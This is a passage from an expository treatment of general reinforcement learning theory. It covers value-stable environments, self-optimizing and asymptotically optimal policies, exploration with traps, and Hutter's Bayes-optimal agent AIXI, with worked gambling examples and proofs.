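Hutter's paper from 2000 also has an example without traps. One of N actions always gives reward 1, the others always give 0, and there is one environment for each possible choice of the rewarded action. The learner can only try the actions one by one, and whatever order it uses, the first N − 1 tries fail in one of the environments. If it could also see what rewards the other actions would have given, it would know the right one after one step. With 1,000 actions, partial feedback therefore raises the worst-case number of errors from 1 to 999.

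The same gap appears in general performance bounds. Poland and Hutter compare learners that choose among a list of experts, which are fixed rules for acting. With full feedback, the bound on the learner's extra loss depends on ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the best expert. When the learner sees only the loss of the expert it followed, the bound typically depends on 1/w or something larger instead, and in general no method can avoid this. For a weight of 1/1000, this raises the term in the bound from about 7 to at least 1,000.

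In the example with N actions, the loss from partial feedback is finite, so it doesn't affect the long-run average. The problem is more persistent when rewards are random, because a good machine can have a bad record after any finite number of pulls, and that record won't improve unless the gambler plays the machine again. This is why the gambler with reserved turns never stops experimenting altogether.

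### Data that depend on the learner

A fixed policy and an environment together generate an ordinary random sequence, so the theory of prediction applies. If the true environment has positive weight, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities for the actions the learner takes. Hutter proved this in 2000 for computable environments, but pointed out that to choose the best action, the learner also needs good forecasts for the actions it does not take. He could guarantee such forecasts for environments in which the forecast errors for all alternatives are at most a constant multiple of the error for the chosen action, but noted that some relevant environments do not have this property.

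The same gap limits what a countable cover can do. Suppose a gambler always pulls machine B, whose odds are known, while machine A's odds could be anything. Every environment in this uncountable class then produces the same data. A mixture containing just one of them gives the right odds for everything the gambler will see, so it meets the standard of Ryabko's prediction theorem, but it may be completely wrong about A. The theorem applies to the data from any fixed policy, but the list of environments it supplies may work only for that policy. A learner that uses the mixture to choose a new policy changes the data the mixture has to predict.

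The effect of an action may also come late. Poland and Hutter illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores more in any single round, whatever the opponent does. But against an opponent who copies the learner's previous move, a learner who always defects gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, while one who always cooperates gets 3 every round. To discover this, the learner must judge cooperation over at least two rounds. If it has no limit on how long effects can take to appear, it must make its trials longer and longer.

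Learning is much easier when the environment's memory has a known limit, so that losses depend only on the current action and the previous m. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each chosen action in a batch longer than m, so at most m rounds in each batch still reflect earlier choices. With a finite set of actions, the learner's total excess loss over the best constant action then grows no faster than T to the power 2/3 over T rounds, so its average excess loss tends to zero. Bounded memory is a strong guarantee of recovery, because each action stops affecting losses after m rounds. Ryabko and Hutter's condition serves a similar purpose but allows the effects of past actions to last indefinitely.

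### Recoverable and value-stable environments

Ryabko and Hutter start from environments that have a best long-run average reward. An environment is explorable if some policy attains a fixed average reward V* with probability 1 and no policy can do better. The running average may swing up and down forever, so they also use the upper average, the highest level that the running average keeps approaching. An environment is upper explorable if some policy attains a fixed upper average with probability 1 and no policy can exceed it.

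An upper explorable environment is recoverable if, after every history that has positive probability given its actions, some policy still attains the best upper average with probability 1. This excludes traps but does not limit how long recovery takes.

Value-stability adds such a limit. An explorable environment is value-stable if there are numbers r₁, r₂, r₃, … between 0 and the maximum reward, with an average that tends to V*, and two functions d(k, ε) and φ(n, ε) with the following properties:

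- for every fixed ε > 0, d(k, ε)/k tends to zero as k grows;
- for every fixed ε > 0, the sum φ(1, ε) + φ(2, ε) + φ(3, ε) + … is finite;
- for every step k and every history h before it, there is a policy p such that, for all n,

P( (r_k + … + r_{k+n}) − (reward of p on steps k to k+n) > d(k, ε) + nε | h ) ≤ φ(n, ε).

Ryabko and Hutter explain the definition with two people. Person B has acted optimally from the start, and the numbers rᵢ are B's expected rewards. Person A has taken k possibly bad actions and only then learns the true environment and tries to catch up. The environment is value-stable if A's rewards over the next n steps fall short of B's by at most d(k, ε) plus ε per step, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The function φ limits the probability of a larger shortfall. Because φ has a finite sum, a larger shortfall occurs, with probability 1, for only finitely many n.

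A only has to limit further losses while getting back to B's level, and does not have to win back what was lost during the first k steps. If d(k, ε) = √k, a million bad actions lead to a further loss of at most about 1,000, apart from the small amount per step. If d(k, ε) = k, the further loss can be as large as a million.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses "recoverable" for a different condition, which suits discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. The best discounted value still attainable after t steps of the worst policy may differ from that attainable after t steps of the optimal policy, but the expected difference must tend to zero as t grows.

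A simple environment can satisfy one of the two conditions and fail the other. Suppose a gambler at the wrong machine must walk for five turns, without reward, to reach the right one. This environment is value-stable because recovery never takes more than five turns. But if each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it, the gambler always loses 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of the attainable value during the walk, so the environment fails the condition of Leike and colleagues. It satisfies their condition if the effective horizon, meaning the number of turns ahead that hold most of the weight, grows without limit, because five turns then become negligible.

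### Exploiting one hypothesis while testing a better one

Ryabko and Hutter's main theorem is that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. In an invented example, a machine has two levers, and the left one always pays one coin. In environment 0, the right lever never pays. In environment j (j = 1, 2, 3, ...), the right lever pays nothing before its 10j-th consecutive pull, then pays two coins on that pull and every later one.

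The best possible average is 1 coin per pull in environment 0 and 2 in all the others. Suppose the gambler normally pulls the left lever, but tests each environment j by pulling the right lever 10j times, starting at step 1,000 · j³. If environment j is the true one, the right lever starts paying during the j-th test, and the gambler can stay with it forever. If environment 0 is the true one, every test fails. The first hundred failed tests cost 50,500 coins in total, but the hundredth begins only at step one billion, so the average after it is still above 0.9999 coins per pull. The gambler never stops testing, but the fraction of pulls spent on tests goes to zero.

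The general construction applies this idea to an arbitrary list of environments. If they are all deterministic, it works as follows:

1. Take the first environment on the list that is consistent with the history as the working hypothesis. Follow its optimal policy until the average reward is within ε of its best value.
2. Choose the first consistent environment with a higher best value as a rival. Test it by following its optimal policy.
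3. If the rewards fall short of what the rival predicts, drop the rival and choose another. If they keep up, return to the working hypothesis, reduce ε, and then test the same rival again.
4. Whenever the history contradicts the working hypothesis, replace it with another consistent environment from the list.

The learner can't switch between the same two hypotheses forever. A test that goes well may continue until the total number of steps has tripled. If rewards stay at the rival's level for that long, the overall average rises above the best value possible under the working hypothesis. If this happens repeatedly, the working hypothesis must be wrong; otherwise, the rival must be wrong.

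The true environment, or another that gives the same results, therefore becomes the working hypothesis after finitely many replacements. From then on, value-stability limits the reward lost to the remaining tests. The rival environment's function d limits how far rewards can fall short before the test fails, and the working hypothesis's function d limits the reward lost while getting back to its level of reward. Both limits are small compared with the number of steps already taken.

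When rewards are random, a bad run rarely rules out an environment. Ryabko and Hutter therefore compare the probabilities that an environment ν and the mixture ξ assign to the history h. They treat ν as consistent as long as ν(h)/ξ(h) is at least 2⁻ˢ, where s starts at 1. For the true environment, this ratio stays above some positive number with probability 1. For an environment whose long-run predictions are incompatible with the truth, it tends to zero. Each time the working hypothesis fails the test, s increases by one and the threshold halves, so an unlucky start cannot permanently exclude the true environment.

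By Bayes' rule, ν(h)/ξ(h) is the posterior weight of ν divided by its prior weight. So the construction already uses a countable prior, but only to discard hypotheses, not to maximise expected reward under the mixture. Hutter's 2002 theorem about Bayes-optimal policies assumes that a self-optimizing policy exists, and checking value-stability is usually much easier than proving directly that one does.

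### Which environments qualify

Passive environments are value-stable. A forecaster who learns the true process can give correct probabilities from the next step on, however bad the earlier forecasts were, so d is a constant and φ is zero.

A Markov decision process is an environment in which the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend only on the action and the current observation, called the state. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Ryabko and Hutter prove that every ergodic process with finitely many states is value-stable. Person A can travel to a state on person B's route and then follow B's policy. The journey's expected length is finite and does not depend on how long A has been making mistakes. The result extends to many finite processes with hidden states.

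The next example has infinitely many states. A gambler faces an endless row of arms, numbered from 0, and the i-th arm pays one coin with a fixed probability δᵢ. On each turn the gambler can pull the current arm, move up by one arm, or move down. Moving pays nothing. The best long-run average is the smallest number that no δᵢ exceeds. If no arm reaches it, an optimal policy keeps moving up, but more and more slowly.

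If moving down always takes the gambler straight back to arm 0, the environment is value-stable. Person B can climb slowly enough to be no higher than arm √t at step t. After k steps, person A can return to arm 0 in one move and reach B's arm in about √k more moves, so d(k, ε) = √k is enough.

If moving down takes the gambler down by only one arm, the environment is still recoverable, because the gambler can always walk back. But if arm 0 always pays and the others never do, person A needs n moves to get back after n moves up, and person B collects n coins in that time. Recovery costs as many coins as the mistake did, so the environment is not value-stable.

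### When recovery takes as long as the mistake

Ryabko and Hutter also show that the main theorem fails if d(k, ε) may grow in proportion to k. Their counterexample has two actions, a and b, and no observations apart from the rewards. In environment ν₀, a always pays 1 and b always pays 0. In environment νₛ, for s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a also pays 1, but b pays 2 if two conditions hold:

- the learner has taken a at least s times;
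- its longest unbroken run of b is longer than the total number of times it has taken a.

Otherwise b pays 0.

The best average is 1 in ν₀ and 2 in every νₛ. A learner can reach 2 by taking action a exactly s times and then b forever. After taking action a 1,000 times, a learner can still recover, but it needs to take b more than 1,000 times in a row, so the length of the recovery grows in proportion to k.

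Suppose a policy that reaches an average reward of 2 in every νₛ is run in ν₀. Until b first yields 2, νₛ gives the same rewards as ν₀, so the policy takes the same actions in both up to that step. By then it has taken b more often than a, and a at least s times. Only a has yielded rewards in ν₀, so the average there is below 1/2. Since this holds for every s, the average in ν₀ falls below 1/2 infinitely often, although always taking a would give an average of 1. The argument also covers randomised policies, because their action probabilities are the same in both environments until the first reward of 2.

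Waiting longer between tests makes the tests longer. Suppose a learner in ν₀ takes a 10 times and then tests b by taking it 11 times in a row, which brings its average down to 0.48. It needs another 1,079 a's to raise the average to 0.99. By then it has taken a 1,089 times, so the next test takes 1,090 b's in a row, and the average falls to 0.497. In the earlier two-lever example, the length of each test was fixed in advance, so the gambler could make the tests as rare as necessary.

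All the environments in this counterexample are recoverable, so recoverability alone does not guarantee a self-optimizing policy. It does guarantee a weaker result: for every countable class of recoverable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a policy that attains the best upper average in each one. The policy returns to every environment in the class infinitely often and follows that environment's optimal policy until the average is close enough to the best value or the history makes the environment too improbable. In the counterexample, the learner who keeps testing b also attains the best upper average. In ν₀ its average approaches 1 infinitely often but also keeps falling below 1/2. In νₛ it finds the reward of 2 and can stay with it.

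They also have a result for environments with traps. It replaces the best average with the average an agent can still attain after the worst finite history. If the agent can recover to this level quickly enough, a single policy reaches at least that level in every environment of a countable class. In the heaven and hell example the level is 0, so the guarantee is empty, but it is useful when the agent can still get a positive average after the worst trap.

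A variant of the same counterexample proves that the function φ must not depend on the history either. However, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) point out in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* that any countable class of passive environments is learnable, which suggests that φ may be allowed to depend on past observations.

### Learnable without value-stability, and unlearnable with it

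Value-stability is sufficient for a countable class, but not necessary. The class in the counterexample is unlearnable, but if we remove ν₀, a simple policy is self-optimizing for all the remaining environments, even though none of them is value-stable. The learner repeats rounds of one a followed by a run of b's longer than the number of a's so far, until b gives reward 2. In νₛ this happens after at most s rounds, and the learner then takes b forever. The long runs of b's do no lasting harm because one of them is certain to succeed.

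For uncountable classes, value-stability does not guarantee that a self-optimizing policy exists. If each correct guess of the next symbol earns a reward of 1, every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s is a passive and therefore value-stable environment. But every deterministic guessing rule gets every symbol wrong on at least one sequence, so no deterministic policy is self-optimizing for the whole class.

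Other uncountable classes are learnable, such as the pairs of odds for the slot machines. Ryabko and Hutter note that self-optimizing policies were already known for uncountable classes of finite ergodic Markov decision processes.

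## What it can mean for a learner to be optimal in every environment

Ryabko and Hutter judge a learner by its long-run average reward. Much of the later work on general environments uses discounted reward and compares the learner with a different benchmark. A class of environments can have an optimal learner under one standard and none under another, so the choice of standard affects whether the class meets the condition in Ryabko's question. In each case below, the learner must meet the standard in every environment μ in the class C.

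### Average reward with and without a deadline

Suppose the learner knows that it will act for exactly m turns. It can then use a different policy πₘ for each m, and its average reward should approach the best possible for that many turns:

(1/m) · [ max_p E(r₁ + … + rₘ | p, μ) − E(r₁ + … + rₘ | πₘ, μ) ] → 0 as m → ∞

Here E is the expected value and p ranges over all policies. The difference in brackets is the regret, the expected reward the learner loses by not knowing the environment.

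Without a deadline, a single policy has to satisfy

(r₁ + … + rₘ)/m → V* with probability 1,

where V* is the best attainable long-run average in μ. This is the self-optimizing standard.

No single policy is self-optimizing in Ryabko and Hutter's counterexample, where action a always gives reward 1 and, in environment νₛ, action b gives 2 only after at least s a's and a longer run of b's. But a short calculation shows that a learner can succeed if it knows the number of steps m in advance. It takes a √m times and then b √m + 1 times, stays with b if the last b was rewarded, and otherwise returns to a. With m = 10,000, its average reward is 0.99 in ν₀, where b is never rewarded, and 1.97 in every νₛ with s up to 100. As m grows, these averages tend to 1 and 2. This learner needs only one such test, whereas a learner without a deadline must keep testing for larger values of s.

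A self-optimizing policy can also fail the standard with a deadline. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the step at which it first takes a certain action. For any deadline, the best plan is to wait until the last step. An agent that follows the limit of these plans as the deadline goes to infinity waits forever and gets nothing.

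In an invented variant, a gambler who has saved for k turns can collect one coin per turn for the next k turns, and then nothing ever again. The best average over m turns is about 1/2, but the long-run average is 0 whatever the gambler does. A gambler who saves forever is therefore self-optimizing, yet falls about 1/2 short of the best average over m turns for every m. A self-optimizing gambler can't keep falling short like this if the best average over m turns converges to V*.

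### Discounting and the effective horizon

A discount function gives the reward at step k a weight γₖ, and the weights have a finite sum. Let Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + … be the total weight from step t onwards. After a history h of t − 1 steps, the discounted value of a policy π is

W(π, h) = E(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h) / Γₜ

Dividing by Γₜ keeps values between 0 and 1 if rewards are in that range. Without the division, every value would shrink to zero as t grew, and all policies would look equally good in the limit.

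The effective horizon at step t is the smallest k for which Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ is at most ε, which means that at least 1 − ε of the remaining weight falls within the next k steps. Under geometric discounting, γₖ is the k-th power of a fixed number γ below 1, and the horizon is the same at every step. With γ = 0.95, half the remaining weight lies in the next 14 steps and 90% in the next 45.

With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), Γₜ is 1/t, so the share of the remaining weight beyond the next n steps is t/(t + n). Half the remaining weight lies in the next t steps and 90% in the next 9t. A learner at step 1,000 therefore looks about 1,000 steps ahead, and at step one million about a million. Hutter finds this kind of growth natural, since people aged k rarely plan more than about k years ahead.

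Hutter proved that, for any discount weights that never increase, if the average and the discounted value of a reward sequence both converge, they converge to the same number. But either can converge without the other. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have an average of 1/2, while their geometrically discounted value with γ = 0.9 alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47 forever. If runs of ones and zeros keep doubling in length, the average swings between 1/3 and 2/3, but the discounted value converges when the horizon grows fast enough. Under the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), one converges exactly when the other does.

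### Strong, weak and in-mean optimality

The discounted standards use the gap Gₜ = W*(h) − W(π, h), where h is the history the learner has actually produced by step t and W*(h) is the best value any policy could attain from there.

- Strong asymptotic optimality: Gₜ → 0 with probability 1.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: (G₁ + … + Gₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1.
- Asymptotic optimality in mean: E(Gₜ) → 0.

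*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduces the strong and weak versions. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains how they relate to the version in mean. Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other.

Suppose one slot machine always pays and another never does, and a gambler pulls the bad machine only on turns 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The gambler makes 20 bad pulls in the first million turns, so the policy is self-optimizing and weakly optimal. But under geometric discounting, the policy's value is certain to fall short of the optimal value by at least 1 − γ at each bad pull, so the policy is not optimal in mean.

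For the reverse case, a hypothetical gambler divides time into stages that double in length and plays only the bad machine throughout stage n with probability 1/n, independently of the other stages. The expected gap tends to zero. But the probabilities 1/n have an infinite sum, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad stages. Each bad stage takes up about half of the time elapsed by its end, so the average gap rises to about 1/2 again and again.

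The average and discounted standards differ on the choice between heaven and hell. Under the average standards, every policy fails in one of the two environments, and a deadline doesn't help. But Gₜ is zero for every policy from the second step on, because all actions in hell are equally worthless. So even a learner that always begins with action 1, and therefore ends up in hell in one of the environments, is strongly optimal in both. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and consider it unavoidable when environments contain traps.

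So for this pair of environments, the condition in Ryabko's question fails under the average standards and holds trivially under the discounted ones.

### What is possible in all computable deterministic environments

Lattimore and Hutter let C be the countable class of all deterministic environments that a computer program can simulate. Their policies are deterministic functions of the history, but need not be computable. They proved four results:

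- For any computable discount function, no policy is strongly optimal.
- For any discount function, no computable policy is weakly optimal.
- Under geometric discounting, a non-computable policy is weakly optimal.
- Under the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no policy is weakly optimal, computable or not.

An example with two actions, up and down, and no observations shows why strong optimality fails. In environment μ, up always gives reward 1/2 and down always gives reward 0, so the best value is always 1/2. Suppose a policy π is strongly optimal.

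The block at step t is the shortest run of steps starting at t that holds more than a quarter of the remaining weight. If π takes down throughout a block, its value at the start of the block is at most 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8, which leaves a gap of at least 1/8. The gap must tend to zero in μ, so there is a step T after which π never takes down for a whole block.

A second environment ν gives the same rewards as μ until the learner takes down throughout a block that starts at step T or later. From the last step of that block onwards, down gives a reward of 1. The environment ν is computable because T is fixed and a program can work out the length of each block.

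The policy π never completes such a block in μ. Since μ and ν give identical rewards until a block is completed, π takes the same actions in ν and never receives the reward of 1, so its value in ν stays at or below 1/2. A policy that chose down at every step from t onwards would miss the reward of 1 only on the steps before the last one in the block. Those steps hold at most a quarter of the weight, because the block is the shortest run that holds more than a quarter. The value of that policy is therefore at least 3/4, so π has a gap of at least 1/4 at every step from T on. This contradicts the assumption that π is strongly optimal.

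With γ = 0.9, a block is three steps long. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing the action "down" three times in a row, although in ν choosing "down" three times in a row would raise its value from 1/2 to 0.81.

The proof needs a fixed T, and Leike stresses that the result holds only for deterministic policies. A randomised policy can avoid it. With γ = 0.9, suppose the learner takes down at step t with probability t^(−1/3), independently each time, until down pays 1, and then always takes down. In μ its gap is at most half of t^(−1/3), which tends to zero. But the probability of three downs in a row starting at step t is about 1/t, which has an infinite sum over t, so such runs keep occurring. The policy is therefore strongly optimal in both μ and ν, whatever T is.

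Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also rely on randomness. They study a relaxed standard in which the gap must eventually stay below every level above a fixed ε. Their agent predicts its own future rewards without a model of the environment, and takes a random action at a small constant rate forever. It meets the standard if its hypotheses include the true distribution of those rewards. Kim and Lee cite Lattimore and Hutter's theorem as ruling out deterministic policies for every ε below 1/4. The proof above covers only ε below 1/8, because a block of downs in μ may reduce the value by no more than 1/8.

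**Weak optimality needs a non-computable policy.** Given any computable π, a program can simulate it and give a reward of 1 whenever the learner's action differs from the one π would take, and 0 otherwise. In this environment π always misses the reward, so its gap is always 1. The argument does not apply to a policy that uses true random numbers, since no program can predict its choices. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computer with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, but thought it unlikely.

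Under the policy that works for geometric discounting, the learner keeps a list of all the environments in the class and uses the first one consistent with the history as its model. It normally follows the optimal policy for that model. At each step n, with probability 1/n, it begins a burst of about log n steps in which it chooses actions by coin toss. These bursts take up only about a hundred of the first million steps, and their share of all steps tends to zero.

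The true environment is on the list, so the model changes only finitely often. Suppose the final model's optimal policy were worse than the best by some fixed amount on a share of steps that did not vanish. The probabilities 1/n over those steps would sum to infinity, so infinitely many bursts would begin on them. Under geometric discounting, there is a fixed number h of steps within which the true optimal policy would reveal the model's mistake. A long enough burst follows that policy for h steps by chance with probability at least 2⁻ʰ. Eventually one would, and the history would contradict the model.

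Replacing the coin tosses with fixed sequences that pass every computable test of randomness makes the policy a deterministic function of the history. No program can generate such sequences or find the first consistent environment in the class of all computable environments.

The weights 1/(k(k + 1)) rule this out because a learner at step t must explore until about step 2t to cover half of the remaining weight. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, up gives reward 1/2 and down gives 1/4, but in some variants down gives 1 forever once the learner has taken it on every step from some t to 2t. If the learner runs this test infinitely often, its average value in the original environment is infinitely often at least 1/64 below the best. If it stops testing, it has a gap of at least 1/8 in one of the variants. Delaying the test makes it proportionally longer, as in Ryabko and Hutter's counterexample.

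A less far-sighted learner avoids this because it spends a shrinking share of its time on tests. The positive result does not extend to Bayes-optimal policies, since Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no such policy is weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments.

### Exploring until something irreversible happens

An asymptotically optimal learner must explore for a whole effective horizon infinitely often, however many earlier attempts have failed. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work out what this means where exploration can be fatal. Their theorem for strongly optimal agents has these assumptions:

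- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent is strongly optimal in every environment with computable probabilities, including random ones and ones with traps.
- The true environment μ belongs to this class.
- With probability 1, the agent's value in μ does not come arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often. They call this the No Heaven Assumption. It still allows a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not near-maximal rewards over most of the effective horizon again and again.

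An event can be anything that an infinite history may or may not contain. It is accessible infinitely often if a type of situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and each time, following a fixed computable deterministic plan for a fixed number of steps k would cause the event with probability greater than a fixed ε > 0. The theorem is that, with probability 1, every such event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. For weakly optimal agents, the result covers only situations that take up a positive share of all steps in the long run.

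The proof first shows that the agent tries every such plan infinitely often. Suppose it tried one only n times, although the situation kept recurring. Some computable environment behaves like μ until the plan has been carried out n + 1 times, then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent's history is the same in both environments. If the plan is one step long, then each time the situation recurs, one more try would bring a value of 1, while the agent's value stays below some fixed number less than 1. The gap between the two values therefore does not vanish, which contradicts strong optimality. Induction on the number of steps extends this to longer plans.

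Each separate attempt causes the event with probability greater than ε, so the chance of avoiding it through n attempts is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that chance is less than one in 20,000 after 1,000 attempts.

In the paper's title, the event is the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its normal capacity to reach that state. They concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program. The theorem itself doesn't require any loss of normal capacity. Its conclusion would also hold if the agent could destroy itself only by going over a cliff and someone fenced the cliff off.

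It also requires a fixed minimum chance of destruction at each opportunity. If the chances were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, an agent that took every opportunity would still survive forever with probability about 58%.

The result depends heavily on how large the class is. The agent has to keep trying the plan because one more attempt might lead to endless reward in some environment in the class. If C instead contains only environments where jumping off the cliff is fatal, an optimal learner never has to jump.

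### Whether this is a standard to want

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for a Bayes-optimal agent to stop exploring, for reasons similar to those that kept one of them from testing a childhood idea. He wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly, but he never tried it and accepted that he might be missing something wonderful forever. Leike credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the observation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

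Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest guarantee. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. If the effective horizon stays bounded, Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help tends to zero. They tested an approximate version in a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and approximations of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. One of these agents was Inq, a randomised Bayesian agent that is strongly optimal under geometric discounting. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps, which gave it an advantage over the three agents because its mentor knew where the traps were.

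Leike defends asymptotic optimality mainly by ruling out the alternatives. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. Which policy maximises expected reward under a prior depends on the prior, and traps make it impossible to guarantee that average regret goes to zero. Asymptotic optimality is attainable and does not depend on a prior, but it places no limit on how badly the learner does in any finite period.

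The case for optimality in mean is stronger in environments where the effect of past mistakes fades. Leike proved that if an environment is recoverable in the discounted sense, a policy that is optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than the number of turns. The policy therefore meets the average standard at every large deadline without knowing the deadline. The proof requires that the discount weights be positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon at turn t grow more slowly than t.

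Geometric weights meet these conditions, but their fixed horizon makes recoverability hard to satisfy, as in the earlier five-turn walk example. With weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows roughly like √t. This growth is slow enough for the theorem and makes every finite Markov decision process recoverable if the learner can reach every state from every other state.

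## Hutter's Bayes-optimal agent and what it guarantees

Hutter's agent treats the mixture ξ as if it were the true environment and follows the policy with the highest expected reward in it. Hutter gave a short proof in 2002 that, for a countable class, this policy is as good in the long run as any other, provided that some policy is optimal in every environment in the class. The strength of this guarantee depends on whether the agent has a deadline.

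### Choosing an action

Suppose the agent acts for m turns in total and has reached turn k with history h. Let eₖ stand for the observation and reward on turn k. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, the agent's next action is

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ … eₘ | h, aₖ … aₘ)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. For every history that could precede the last turn, the agent finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then goes back one turn, averages over the possible outcomes of each action, picks the best action, and repeats this until it reaches the present. Theorists call this procedure expectimax because it alternates expected values with maxima. With two actions and two possible outcomes per turn, planning 20 turns ahead involves about a trillion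 possible histories.

The formula accounts for learning and exploration without a separate rule for either. The mixture's forecasts after h use the posterior weights w(ν | h), and forecasts further ahead use the weights the agent would have by then. An experiment is worthwhile if the agent expects to gain more reward from better later choices than it loses by experimenting.

In the earlier example, machine A pays with probability 3/4 in one environment and 1/4 in the other, and each environment has weight 1/2. If machine B now pays with probability 0.55 in both, an agent with one turn left pulls B, because A pays with probability only 0.5 under the mixture. With two turns left, the agent still starts with B, for an expected total of 1.10 coins. Starting with A would give 1.0875, even though a win would raise A's probability of paying on the last turn to 0.625. With three turns left, the agent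 starts with A, because that gives an expected total of 1.684 coins, compared with 1.65 for starting with B.

The position of the sum over environments in the formula matters. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which concerns a quantum version of Hutter's agent, prints it outside the later maximisations. Taken literally, this describes an agent that plans as if it will know the true environment right after its next action. Evidence has no value to such an agent, so in the example it would pull B on every turn, however many turns remained. In the environment where A pays 3/4 of the time, it would lose 0.2 coins per turn forever.

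### AIXI

The agent works with any countable class of environments and any positive weights. Hutter's best-known version, AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, uses the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that rise towards the true value. This class is countable because there are only countably many programs. It includes all environments with computable probabilities, as well as environments whose probabilities add up to less than 1. Meulemans and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends.

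AIXI's prior gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)). K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on a fixed universal machine, meaning one that can simulate every other machine. An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits gets about a million times as much weight as one whose shortest program has 30. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

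No valid program may be the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The proofs below still work if the sum is less than 1. We can also define the mixture, up to a constant factor, by feeding the universal machine random coin tosses as its program. The probability of a series of observations and rewards is then the chance that such a program would produce them in response to the agent's actions.

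The choice of universal machine changes K by at most a constant, because a program for one machine will run on another when preceded by a fixed translating program. If that translator has 50 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The weight stays positive, so results that hold for any positive weights still hold, but the choice of machine can greatly affect how soon they become useful.

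No program can compute AIXI, so it is a theoretical ideal. Leike proved that no algorithm can even produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's actions. For any ε > 0, however, an algorithm can produce guesses that settle on a policy whose value under the mixture is within ε of the maximum.

### The value of a mixture is an average

Let V(π, ν) be the expected average reward of policy π over m turns in environment ν, and let V*(ν) be the highest such average that any policy can reach in ν. The first fact behind Hutter's results is that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the environment:

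V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

The probability of a history is the product of the policy π's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. A mixture averages the response probabilities and leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so it also averages the expected rewards. Running π in the mixture is like drawing an environment at random according to the weights and then running π in it.

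The best attainable value is not linear, but it is convex:

V*(ξ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · V*(ν)

The left side uses a single policy for all the environments, while the right side uses the best policy for each one. The difference between them is the value lost by not knowing the environment. In the heaven and hell example with equal weights, the left side is about 1/2 and the right side is 1.

The second fact is true by definition. The Bayes-optimal policy, written β here, has the highest value under the mixture. Combined with linearity, this means that for every policy π,

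Σ w(ν) · V(β, ν) ≥ Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

The main results all follow from this inequality.

### Pareto optimality

The policy β is Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in one, its weighted sum would exceed β's, because every environment has positive weight, and this would contradict the inequality. The result holds for any class, though it can be a weak guarantee in large ones.

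Hutter also proves a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which is the inequality itself. A rival's weighted gains over β in some environments can't exceed its weighted losses in others. Suppose two environments have weights 0.9 and 0.1. A rival that does 0.02 worse than β in the first can do at most 0.18 better in the second. If it does 0.02 worse in the second, it can do at most 0.0022 better in the first.

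A rival that does worse than AIXI in one environment could do better in a more complex one, and its possible gain for a given loss doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the second environment. If the rival does worse only in one environment, by 0.0001, it could do up to about 0.1 better in an environment that needs ten more bits to describe. AIXI's advantage is therefore concentrated in simple environments.

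In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by summing its values over computable environments, each weighted by 2^(−K). Leike shows that a policy gets the maximum score exactly when it is balanced Pareto optimal for the same weights. So AIXI's top score follows from its definition, and the score depends on the same choice of universal machine.

### The self-optimizing theorem

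Balanced Pareto optimality compares β with rivals across the whole class. The self-optimizing theorem turns this into a guarantee for each environment. Let S(π, ν) = V*(ν) − V(π, ν) be the shortfall of π in ν, which is never negative. For any rival π and any environment ν in the class,

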